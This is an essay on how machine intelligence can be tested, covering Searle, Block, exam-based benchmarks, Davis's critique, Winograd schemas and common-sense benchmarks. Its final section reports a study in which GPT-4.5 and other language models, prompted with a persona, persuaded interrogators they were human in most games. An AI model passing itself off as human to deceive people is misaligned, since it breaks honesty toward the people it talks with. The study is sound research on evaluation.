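The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding, an objection that would apply even if a machine gave perfect answers for years. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. If the people outside send in a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, then ask whether the man ate it, Searle can pass out the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story is about a hamburger. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese, even though he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program.

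The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand a word of Chinese. If someone then says that a second subsystem in his head understands Chinese, he asks what reason they have to think so. They can't just point to the good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

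Searle is right that this would beg the question. But he infers from his own failure to understand the symbols that nothing in the system understands them, and his opponents reject that inference. Further questioning can't settle the dispute, since both sides accept that the answers would be perfect. *Cultural Competence in Context* argues that objections like Searle's understate how much competence fluent conversation requires. That is a good reason to treat a pass as serious evidence of competence, but Searle could accept this and still deny that the machine understands anything.

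Searle's Chinese room argument applies just as well to exams. The hamburger story and its question are a small reading-comprehension test, so if correct answers from the room don't prove understanding, neither do correct answers on an exam.

Block objects to a narrower idea, that a capacity to respond sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side always responds sensibly. To reply, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then types the next sentence from it. The machine can respond sensibly to any remark, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it says. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible answers doesn't count as intelligence, not that a machine must work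 as a human brain does.

Philosophers have challenged that claim in different ways. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a version of the view that internal wiring makes no difference to whether a system has a mind. Someone who holds that view can accept that a perfect look-up machine would have a mind.

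A more practical objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation of about a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next. If the interrogator types half of the hundred sentences, that machine still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He is right, but his example does little to weaken the more modest claim that success in a long conversation is good evidence of intelligence in machines people can actually build.

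An exam doesn't have the same protection against look-up tables. If the questions and their order are known, the answers to a hundred four-option items fit into 25 bytes, since each answer takes two bits. If the questions are shuffled, the machine also has to store enough text to recognize each one, but that is still a trivial amount. Examiners can defend against this by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but the defence fails to the extent that the questions, or close copies of them, have reached the machine in advance. The table doesn't have to be complete, either. A machine that has stored 60 of the hundred answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 70%. In conversation, a look-up machine with a missing line has no sensible reply and has to fall back on tricks like ELIZA's.

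## The case for science and mathematics exams

Anyone who proposes exams as a measure of machine intelligence has to explain why a machine couldn't pass by looking up the answers. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni accept that a program could look up some answers, but argue that it won't get far that way, because a school exam mixes questions about simple facts with ones that require an understanding of how the world works.

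### Abilities and requirements

Clark and Etzioni think machine intelligence can't yet be defined precisely, so they list the minimum abilities an intelligent machine should have. It should answer a wide variety of questions, answer complex ones, and show common sense and knowledge of the world. It should also acquire new knowledge "scalably", which rules out having people type in every fact.

They also require the test itself to be clearly measurable, graduated in difficulty, hard to game, ambitious but realistic, and motivating. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, set similar requirements, including objective scoring and a way to measure gradual progress, but they proposed a series of events modelled on the decathlon rather than exams.

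Exams are easy to score because marking rules already exist, and researchers can compare a program's score with pupils' results. Etzioni told MIT Technology Review that exams could put researchers' understanding of progress "on an objective footing". Teams that build programs in different ways can compare how many questions each program answers correctly on the same exam.

Exam questions also get harder, both within a paper and from one school year to the next. The Allen Institute's program Aristo averaged 75% on fourth-grade science questions, 63% on eighth-grade ones and 41% on twelfth-grade ones, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. This decline wasn't guaranteed, since questions that are harder for children need not be harder for a program. Researchers could work on raising these scores at several levels at once, whereas a win rate in the imitation game may stay near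 zero for years.

*Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI* (Clark, 2015) made the argument earlier, also using the phrase "ambitious but realistic". It proposed exams for children aged six to eleven, which have hard questions in language simple enough for a program to process. The 2016 article extends the range to eighteen. Clark admits that answering children's science questions isn't a useful application in itself. He expects the benefit to come from the language understanding and world modelling that a program would need to answer them well, which could also be used in education, medicine and scientific discovery.

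Anyone who has been to school understands what it means to pass an exam, which can make exams a motivating goal. Clark and Etzioni point to their institute's competition on eighth-grade science, which attracted more than 700 teams. But it also offered a first prize of $50,000, so the turnout doesn't show how much the exam itself attracted them.

Exams are least suited to testing whether a program can acquire knowledge scalably. Clark and Etzioni argue that a program will probably need advances in machine reading to learn enough to pass, because attempts to enter the knowledge by hand had failed. This is a prediction about how engineers will have to build the program, but a program with every fact entered by hand would get the same marks as one that had learned them by reading.

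### From looking up a fact to understanding an experiment

Most of Clark and Etzioni's examples come from the Regents science exam for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten. One of the easiest questions is which object conducts electricity best: a wax crayon, a plastic spoon, a rubber eraser or an iron nail. A program can answer it without knowing what nails are used for, either by checking a database of materials or by searching a large collection of text for the option that most often appears near "conductor".

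A slightly harder question is which example describes an organism taking in nutrients. The options are a dog burying a bone, a girl eating an apple, an insect crawling on a leaf and a boy planting tomatoes. Probably no textbook has a sentence about a girl taking in nutrients by eating an apple, so the program has to combine two facts, that eating is a way of taking in nutrients and that apples contain them. It can't just look for food, because bones, leaves and tomatoes are food too.

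Word associations can also point to the wrong answer. In another question, fourth graders are planning a roller-skate race and need the best surface. "Sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near "race", while "gravel" goes with "graders" because a grader is also a machine for smoothing roads. To choose blacktop for the right reason, a program has to know that people skate on a surface, that a smooth surface is best for skating, and that blacktop is smooth.

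In the most interesting example, a student puts two identical plants in the same type and amount of soil and gives them the same amount of water. She puts one near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. The question is whether she is testing how plants respond to light, air, water or soil. The words "soil" and "water" appear in the description but "light" doesn't, so a program that matches words will tend to choose wrongly.

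A pupil can solve the plant question by recognizing the design of the experiment. The student in the question varied only one condition, so any difference between the plants should be due to that condition. To work out that the condition is light, the pupil has to know that a sunny window lets light in and that a dark room has none. Clark and Etzioni add that the pupil must also know something too obvious for an examiner to mention, that a plant put near a window is then near the window. They use this kind of example to answer Davis's complaint that exams leave out what people find easy.

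Some questions test common sense more directly. For example, if a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking, can they most likely identify the objects' shape, colour, ability to reflect light or ability to conduct electricity? Other questions require choosing between true statements. Schoenick and colleagues give a question about what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. One option is that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, which is true but isn't something we learn from earthquakes. The right answer is that the continents are continually moving. A program that checks each option against an encyclopedia could easily get this question wrong.

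### How much of an exam is hard

A few well-chosen examples don't show how common such questions are. In *What's in an Explanation?*, Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, including Clark (2016), sorted 432 questions from third- to fifth-grade exams in fourteen American states. They classed 23% as questions that retrieval methods could handle, such as those about definitions or the properties of objects, and 77% as needing complex inference. The share of complex questions was much higher than in an earlier analysis of fifty questions from the New York exam.

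They also wrote explanations for most of the answers. For a question about which form of energy melts an ice cube, the explanation is that an ice cube is a solid, melting is the change from a solid to a liquid, solids melt when heated, and heat is a kind of energy. The explanations averaged about four sentences, which is a lot of reasoning for questions that look trivial to an adult.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the score a program could get by looking things up. If it answered all of the retrieval questions correctly and guessed at the rest, with four options each, its expected score would be 23% plus a quarter of 77%, or about 42%. New York's pass mark for the fourth-grade exam was 65%. To reach that on these questions, the program would also have to know the answers to about 39% of the complex ones.

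The estimate depends on the sorting, though, and Jansen and colleagues warn that how a program can answer a question depends on what it has available. With a large enough store of knowledge, a program can simply retrieve the answers to many questions that seem to require inference. If somebody has written that a girl who eats an apple is taking in nutrients, a program that finds the sentence doesn't have to infer anything. A program with most of the web may therefore be able to look up many more of an exam's answers than one with a few study guides.

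Clark and Etzioni's other defence against gaming is the variety of the questions. A trick for finding definitions won't help with the question about the two plants, and a trick for spotting experiments won't help with the one about roller skates. This variety is a good reason to doubt that any single shortcut could produce a high score, but it is a weaker defence against a program that combines many shortcuts that each work on a few questions.

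### When "lost" means add

The answers to mathematics questions are harder to look up. In one of Clark and Etzioni's examples, a pie company's employees used 816 eggs in the morning and 1,339 over the whole day, and the question is how many they used in the afternoon. A search won't find the answer, 523, because nobody has had a reason to write about this case, so the program has to work out from the story that it should subtract.

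Clark and Etzioni use two examples to show why solving word problems takes more than arithmetic. In the first, Sara's high school won 5 basketball games and lost 3, and the question is how many games it played. In the second, John had 8 orange balloons but lost 2, and the question is how many he has now. Both use the word "lost", but the first requires adding 5 and 3, while the second requires subtracting 2 from 8. A program that subtracts whenever "lost" appears would get 2 instead of 8 for the first problem.

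The difference is that a lost game still counts as one the team played, but John no longer has the balloons he lost. Clark and Etzioni conclude that a program must model the objects and events in the story as well as do the arithmetic.

The pair of problems doesn't quite prove this. The first ends with "in all" and the second with "now", so a program could learn to add when it sees one phrase and subtract when it sees the other. An examiner could detect this by saying that the team played 8 games in all and lost 3, then asking how many it won, which requires subtraction despite the phrase "in all". The more such variations an exam contains, the harder it is to do well by relying on particular phrases.

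*Standardized Tests as benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 tutorial by Sachan, Seo and colleagues, distinguishes these mathematics questions from elementary science. For elementary science, a program mainly has to find support for an answer in what pupils study. Geometry and algebra have a smaller set of principles, which the program must know and apply. It can often translate the question into a formal language and leave the rest to a solver. Computers have been good at solving equations for decades, so most of the difficulty in simple word problems is in the translation.

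### Questions exactly as written

If researchers could rewrite Sara's problem as "5 + 3", they would have done the difficult part themselves. Clark and Etzioni therefore insist that programs take exams exactly as written, which they say keeps the task clear and standard and prevents anyone from manipulating it. This mattered in practice because researchers had encoded both the knowledge and the questions by hand in earlier attempts to get programs to answer textbook questions, according to Mani (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*.

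Taking exams as written also means including the diagrams. Depending on the paper, 45% to 65% of the questions on a Regents science exam can't be answered without the accompanying diagram. In one question, the pupil must say which letter points to the part of a plant that takes in water and nutrients. In another, the pupil must choose which of several diagrams correctly shows the life cycle of some insects.

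Nearly all of the geometry questions on the SAT, a college admissions test, need their diagrams too. Clark and Etzioni reproduce an example in which a circle with centre O has a radius of 5, the diameter AC is perpendicular to the chord BD, and CE is 2. The task is to find the length of BD. Only the diagram shows that E is the point where the diameter crosses the chord. The distance from O to E is therefore 5 − 2 = 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, half of the chord is √(5² − 3²) = 4, so BD is 8.

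Clark and Etzioni include diagrams because diagrams are very common in exams and because they regard spatial reasoning as fundamental to intelligence. Their own science program, Aristo, couldn't yet meet this standard. Its reported scores left out diagrams and written answers, and Clark and Etzioni say that no system came close to passing a full fourth-grade science exam.

### Why not write new questions for machines?

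Researchers could instead write questions that isolate the ability they want to test, as the Winograd Schema Challenge does with ambiguous pronouns. Clark and Etzioni prefer exam questions because such questions are a "natural sample" of problems and suggest uses in education and science. They also worry that researchers who write questions about common sense will test their own idea of it and miss other parts. If all the questions have the same unusual format, someone may build a program that handles that format and little else.

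Exams also provide more questions. Scientific American (2017) lists the small pool of usable Winograd sentences among that test's drawbacks and quotes Davis, who helped devise the test, as saying that the sentences are "not easy to come up with". A 2016 contest used sixty of them, and the winner got 58% right. With so few questions, chance alone could move a score by about twelve percentage points either way. Schoenick and colleagues obtained 5,083 eighth-grade science questions for their competition and used 2,583 in the final test, which reduces the margin to about two points. But the companies that licensed the questions didn't allow their use outside the competition, so other researchers can't always use a large set of exam questions.

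Davis, who opposes using school exams for this purpose, grants that they stop researchers from making their own benchmark too easy, whether by accident or on purpose. Etzioni also argues that only questions written for people let us measure machines against our own standards. The exams' independence from AI researchers is an advantage, particularly when the people who set a challenge are also building a program to meet it, as the Allen Institute was. But exam questions are "natural" only in the sense that schools use them. Examiners choose them to test what pupils have learned, so they are not a random sample of the problems people have to solve.

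### Intelligence tests and textbooks

The idea of giving machines tests designed for people is much older than Aristo. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) traces it to a 1973 paper by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. Newell complained that psychologists each studied a small part of human thought and never put the parts together. He proposed, among other remedies, building a single program that could take a standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler scale for adults.

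In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) turned this suggestion into a definition of the whole field. They called their approach "psychometric AI", after psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental properties, usually by tests. They first considered defining intelligence as doing very well on every validated intelligence test. They found this too narrow and added tests of other mental abilities, including creativity and mechanical skill. In one of these tests, people list as many unusual uses for tin cans as they can, and trained markers score the lists by fixed criteria.

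Their robot, PERI, had a mechanical arm and a camera. It could take the part of the Wechsler test in which people arrange blocks to match a pattern, and it worked out the solution in less than a second of computing time before arranging the blocks. Other parts of the test were still far beyond it, including one with questions such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

Bringsjord and Schimanski admired the Turing test for giving a definite result, but they thought it had little value as an engineering goal because it can cover any topic. Separate tests let engineers divide the problem and work on one ability at a time. However, engineers then risk ending up with a collection of unrelated tricks. A program that arranges blocks, for example, has no obvious use in answering a question about tyres. Bringsjord and Schimanski therefore proposed aiming for a machine that could do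 well on tests it had never seen.

Clark and Etzioni's proposal is more modest. They think even a single science exam requires a range of abilities, and they don't define intelligence as success on tests. Their proposal is easier to start work on, but success on their exams would support a much smaller claim than success on every validated test of mental ability.

Another forerunner is a challenge from the computer scientist Raj Reddy, who wanted a machine to read a chapter of a textbook and answer the questions at the end. Mani traces it to Reddy's 1988 address *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Reddy's example was a first-year physics book. Clark and Etzioni cite a version from 1996.

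If the chapter is new to the machine, a good result on Reddy's challenge is evidence that it can learn by reading, whereas a candidate in an ordinary exam may have got the knowledge from anywhere. Clark and Etzioni acknowledge that exams don't directly test the reading of textbooks, though they do test whether a program can understand questions, some of which are long stories.

Reddy (2019), in *Grand Challenges of AI*, counted the textbook challenge as met because Aristo had by then answered over 90% of the questions on an eighth-grade Regents science test. Mani was more cautious, noting that the questions were all multiple-choice and had no diagrams, and judged progress on the wider goal of machines that learn by reading and observing to be "moderate". Mani's caution seems justified, partly because Aristo's score shows that it could find the right answers but not that it could learn a subject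 from a new textbook.

### What a pass would leave open

Clark and Etzioni name several aspects of intelligence that exams don't test, including dialogue, speech and physical tasks. They therefore want exams to be part of a battery of tests. A machine might do very well on a science exam without being able to hold a conversation or cross a room.

They do think that exams partly test explanation, since exams for older pupils often ask for reasons as well as answers. This applies only to written answers. Jansen and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions can't directly assess an explanation, and that a program may choose the right option for the wrong reason. In related work that they cite, about 20% of the explanations that programs produced for elementary science answers were completely wrong.

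Clark and Etzioni ask whether a computer that passed standardized tests would be intelligent, and answer "Not necessarily". But they say it would have shown several important skills, including answering sophisticated questions, handling natural language and solving problems that need a great deal of common sense. This claim assumes that a program can't pass without those skills.

Clark and Etzioni also considered the possibility that existing statistical methods would be enough, given more data and computing power. They thought this would be "a startling result" and invited anyone who believed it to prove it on the tests. If such a program succeeded, it could mean either that the methods had produced the understanding Clark and Etzioni were looking for or that the exams had never required it. To find out which, researchers would have to look at how the program reached its answers, or give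 it questions that can't be answered with shortcuts.

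## The case that exams written for people test the wrong things in machines

Ernest Davis's main objection to the exam proposal is that a program could pass a science exam without looking up any answers and still not know things that every pupil taking it knows. He made this argument in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2018), a position paper he first circulated in 2014. He thought a science exam was a more useful goal than winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, as IBM's program Watson had done, but still a poor measure of whether a machine understands basic science.

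### What every pupil knows

Examiners leave out what people find easy because they want to tell pupils apart. A question that everyone answers correctly adds a mark to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Davis gives examples of things that "any fool knows" but the exams don't test. A watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag, and folding it won't help, but a piece cut from it might fit. Opening the window of a warm room when it's cold outside makes the room colder but doesn't change the temperature outdoors.

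More advanced science usually depends on this knowledge too. To follow a chemistry experiment, a student has to know that she can pour liquid from a test tube into a beaker, and that it will spill if she holds the tube upside down over the table. Chemistry textbooks don't explain this. Davis could easily imagine a program that handled the equations of general relativity but had no knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world.

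### Eight questions out of 75

To check whether a program would need everyday knowledge to answer exam questions, Davis sorted the 75 questions in a practice paper for the SAT physics test. The real papers weren't public, so he took one from a commercial study guide. He liked the variety of the questions, 28 of which needed no calculation, but only eight drew on real-world knowledge, most of them in very minor ways.

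He was strict about which questions he counted. He left out any question that mentioned a car but would have worked just as well with "a mass". One question he included asks which physical law describes the change in the "degree of disorder" when gas escapes from a soft drink bottle. A test-taker can choose the law of entropy because of the word "disorder", without thinking about the bottle.

The best of the eight questions is about an airliner with its window shades closed and its wings parallel to the ground. A passenger holds up a chain with a ring on the end, and it points straight at the floor. The test-taker must decide whether the plane could be at rest, moving at a constant velocity, speeding up or slowing down. Only the first two are possible, because the chain would hang at an angle if the plane were changing speed. To work this out, the test-taker has to know that an airliner's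 floor is parallel to its wings and picture what the passenger is doing. Davis found nothing close to this in the other 74 questions.

A program that got all eight questions needing everyday knowledge wrong could still score 89%. The count comes from one practice paper and one person's judgement, but even if three times as many questions had needed everyday knowledge, a program could have failed them all and scored 68%.

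### The weather in March and the bicycle

The fourth-grade Regents exam, which supplied most of Clark and Etzioni's examples, does better in this respect. Davis grants that nearly all of its questions involve real-world knowledge, and he sees some value in it as a test of basic biology. Only 13 of the 45 questions in 2014 were about physics, and he thinks the exam is entirely inadequate for that subject, partly because some of the questions are badly written.

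One question from that year gives the noon temperature in a New York city on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees Fahrenheit. Pupils must use the pattern to predict the temperature on the fifth Wednesday. The expected answer is 54, because the temperature has risen by three degrees each week. But weather doesn't follow an arithmetic sequence. If the pattern continued for another year, the temperature would reach 210 degrees.

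This question tests the wrong thing in a machine, though a teacher could defend it as an exercise in reading a table. A program needs only a rule for filling in the next number of a sequence, and Davis points out that such a rule is much easier to write than a program that recognizes the question as nonsense. If a benchmark has many such questions, he expects researchers to build good test-takers instead of good physical reasoners.

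The other question is about a student who notices that a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The options are that the smooth road has less gravity, more gravity, less friction or more friction, and the expected answer is less friction. Clark and Etzioni use this as a good example, because a program has to compare two situations and reason that a smoother road means less friction and so more speed.

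Davis says the physics is wrong. A bicycle wheel rolls without sliding, so the part touching the road is momentarily at rest. Extra friction should hardly matter once there is enough to stop the wheel slipping, and with very little, as on ice, you can barely ride at all. He thinks a rough road is slower because the bicycle goes up and down too much. A pupil or program that knew this would find no correct option.

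A pupil who knew the physics would probably guess what the examiner wanted and tick "less friction" anyway. Flawed questions can also be removed, and Davis accepts that exams without them would be a reasonable starting point for a short-answer test. These two examples weaken the claim that examiners have checked their questions carefully more than they weaken the case for using exams. The lack of everyday knowledge in exams is a more serious problem, because examiners leave it out for good reasons.

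### No mental age

In 2013, researchers gave a preschool intelligence test to a system based on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, after converting the questions into a form it could handle. They called their paper *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. Computerworld reported that the system was "as smart as a 4-year-old", and other outlets ran similar headlines. Davis calls the headlines absurd, because a four-year-old can make up stories, chat and learn language very quickly, and ConceptNet could do none of this. The researchers later changed the paper's title.

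Children's abilities tend to develop together, so if a child's vocabulary is typical of a four-year-old, you can make a reasonable guess at what else the child can do. But a program might calculate better than any adult and still get something wrong that a toddler knows. "There is no such thing as the mental age of an AI program," Davis writes. He therefore sees little value for AI researchers in knowing which questions a typical five-year-old or seventeen-year-old can answer.

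He does think exams have one serious advantage, which is that the public readily accepts their results. But people may assume that a program that passes an exam is as intelligent as a person who passes it. Clark and Etzioni's title, *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, seems to encourage this mistake, although their subtitle is a question about how intelligent the computer is.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader version of the argument. They compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop tests designed for it. The comparison suits personality questionnaires better than science exams, because a program that correctly answers a chemistry question has at least done something that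 chemists care about.

### Common sense as a hidden requirement

Clark and Etzioni accept that an exam is unlikely to ask about folding a watermelon, but reply that exam questions often require such knowledge indirectly. To answer the question about feeling smooth objects in a bag without looking, for example, a pupil has to know that a bag filled with objects contains those objects, that feeling something means touching it, and that you can't see the colour of something you aren't looking at. Clark and Etzioni consider these facts similar in style to many of Davis's examples.

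Davis partly agrees. In his position paper, he says that the question about the plants in the sunny window and the dark room is very much the kind he wants. In his AI Magazine article, he grants that exams sometimes test common sense implicitly, but "only sporadically and with poor coverage". So the two sides disagree mainly about how much everyday knowledge an exam covers. A few good examples can't settle that, and the only count is Davis's own, which is of a different exam.

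The reply also assumes that a program has to reason as a pupil would. A program might instead have learned from old exam papers that the answer is usually "light" when a question mentions a sunny window and a dark room. We would have to examine the early programs to find out whether they worked like this. But because they could have, a correct answer is weaker evidence of common sense in a program than in a child, who can be presumed to know the everyday facts.

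One way to find out whether a program knows everyday facts is to ask about them directly. Davis returned to the subject in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, written for the OECD after Aristo had passed the eighth-grade exam. He suggested that such a program might be able to say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether you can fold a watermelon. Current language models can answer both questions, but an exam result alone would not have shown that they could.

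### Questions that are easy for people

In AI Magazine, Davis proposed writing new multiple-choice tests called SQUABU ("Science Questions Appraising Basic Understanding"). The basic version covers things that a ten-year-old knows but that are too obvious for any school to teach. Another version requires high-school students to connect formal science with everyday experience.

The article explains how to write questions that a program can't answer by finding the right sentence on the web. One method is to ask about something so obviously impossible that nobody has bothered to say so, such as folding a watermelon. The test also needs questions about things that are possible but pointless, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon, or the program will learn to answer "impossible" every time.

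Another method is to write questions that require combining facts from different places. One question is about Malcolm Harrison, a farmer who died more than 200 years ago and had a dozen horses. Are any of the horses likely to be alive today? A program can look up how long horses live, but it also has to infer that Harrison and his horses were alive at the same time. In 2015, Davis wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if programs could answer this kind of question in ten years.

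The high-school version includes an experiment in which heated potassium chlorate gives off oxygen, which bubbles through a tube into an upside-down glass beaker full of water. One question is what would change if the tubes and the beaker were made of stainless steel. The chemistry would be the same, but nobody could see how much gas had collected. Students would probably find this easy, but a program that knew only the chemistry might miss this.

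Davis preferred more realistic tasks in principle, such as controlling a robot, but he chose multiple-choice questions partly because they are easy to mark and partly because they concentrate on common sense. He expected researchers working on a larger task to neglect common sense in favor of whatever brought quicker results. Pupils' results on school exams are known, but Davis hadn't tried his questions on pupils, and he admitted to being much less confident that high-school students would do well than that fourth-graders would.

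### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, and its history shows what can happen to questions written specially for machines. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that history. Two of its authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to create the test.

Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In the example of the trophy and the suitcase, "it" refers to the suitcase if "too large" is changed to "too small". The program sees only one of the two sentences, chosen at random. A crude rule, such as always choosing the noun mentioned last, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores only 50%, the same as guessing. People usually get more than 90% right.

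The authors also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve from word associations. They rejected a pair in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast" in one version and so "slow" in the other, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining pairs seemed to require common sense about sizes, feelings or obligations.

Programs did little better than chance in the 2016 contest, which used pronoun problems from existing texts rather than true schemas. On the standard set of 273 sentences, language models' best score rose from about 64% in 2018 to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The November model had extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88.3% without that training.

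Kocijan and colleagues concluded that their test was easy for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding. Other researchers later found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Those associations don't explain the high scores, because a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57% on average. When another study made the marking stricter and changed the training, the scores fell significantly.

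The authors were confident that the models lacked common sense because the same kind of model made glaring mistakes elsewhere. That was reasonable in 2022, but their conclusion relied on other tests. The schemas alone couldn't show whether a model that scored 90% had common sense or had found another way to choose the right noun. Davis had made the same complaint about exams.

### The question-writers' own biases

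Clark and Etzioni objected that researchers writing questions specifically for machines would test their own idea of common sense. Davis accepted that letting AI researchers set the test puts "the foxes in charge of the chicken coops", but he expected this to distort the results much less than using tests designed for people.

Davis's own questions suggest that he underestimated the problem. The position paper ends with a long list of examples, many about containers, which he had been studying for several years. He included a lot of astronomy partly because he likes it, and left out electric circuits because he finds them boring. He says the list isn't meant to be a benchmark, but a real benchmark would also depend on what its writers found interesting. Davis also thought it "not terribly difficult to come up with correct tests", yet his question about a migratory bird in a zoo mistakenly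 lists the answer "The bird will stay in the zoo" twice.

The Winograd schemas were similarly narrow. Davis wrote most of the published ones in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. Kocijan and colleagues admit that only one schema dealt with what people know about other people's beliefs, and none with ethical questions.

Having many people write the questions makes the set larger but can lower its quality. One WinoGrande question gives away its answer by saying that square tablecloths couldn't cover round tables because something was square, then asking whether it was the tables or the tablecloths. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports numerous typos, misleading prompts and questions with equally correct options in HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense. The record of the Regents exams is arguably no worse.

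Correcting the questions may not be enough. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Gevers and Daelemans gave 23 language models four common-sense tests, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag, and revised versions of all four. They then checked whether the scores predicted how well the models did on eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge. After allowing for the models' size and general ability, the scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of these tasks, such as working out what someone falsely believes. They poorly predicted whether a model could recognize sarcasm. The revised tests predicted performance no better than the originals.

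Some of the eight tasks had fewer than a hundred questions, and the study didn't include school science exams, so it doesn't show that exams would predict any better. But it is evidence that a test designed to measure common sense may not measure it.

### Essays, robots and several tests at once

Besides exam-style questions, Davis suggested having programs write essay answers, make sense of equipment manuals and guide robots. Physical tasks can test things that written ones can't. In the furniture challenge proposed in 2015, as Nautilus describes it, the robot would have to hold a piece in exactly the right position while a human teammate turned the screw. Such tasks are harder to mark, but Davis accepted this because he thought working on the right problem mattered more than having a perfect measure.

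Kocijan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after machines solved the schemas. They doubted that any large set of short questions of a single type could adequately test common sense. They suggested asking for free-form answers about a long document, or probing a system interactively, which is close to the oral exam Turing had in mind.

Everyone in this dispute, including Clark and Etzioni, could accept a battery of tests, but combining the results into a single score requires deciding how much each part should count. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all the questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has shown that law questions are a better sign of intelligence.

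In his chapter for the OECD, Davis recommends looking for a system's particular strengths and weaknesses instead of giving it a score out of 100. He still wants questions that seem easy, but he now advises taking them from a natural source where possible rather than making them up for the test. Clark and Etzioni had given much the same reason for using school exams.

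## What judges detect when language models take the Turing test

After language models had mastered the Winograd schemas, Davis and his colleagues suggested questioning a system interactively. Several teams have questioned language models this way in the imitation game, with conflicting results. In one experiment, interrogators mistook the machine for the human in nearly three games out of four. In another, they did so once in 37 games.

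### A thousand five-minute games

The higher figure comes from Jones and Bergen, who recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator asked each witness about four questions.

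The machine witnesses were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The models' basic prompt told them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included things a real participant would know, such as recent news and what the study paid. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a persona prompt as well, which told them to play a particular kind of person. This one was young and introverted, knew internet culture and used slang. The machines had these win rates:

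| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games, or 73%. If the interrogators had been guessing, the standard error of the win rate would be about 3 percentage points. The result is more than seven standard errors above 50%, which rules out luck. Each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so a few gullible people can't have produced the result either.

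A win rate so far above 50% also means that the interrogators could tell the two witnesses apart but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5's persona usually fitted their idea of a person better than the real person did.

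The students were better than the Prolific users at spotting each machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what they shared with the human witnesses, such as current slang and knowledge of lunch spots on campus. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human, over a fellow student, in more than two thirds of games.

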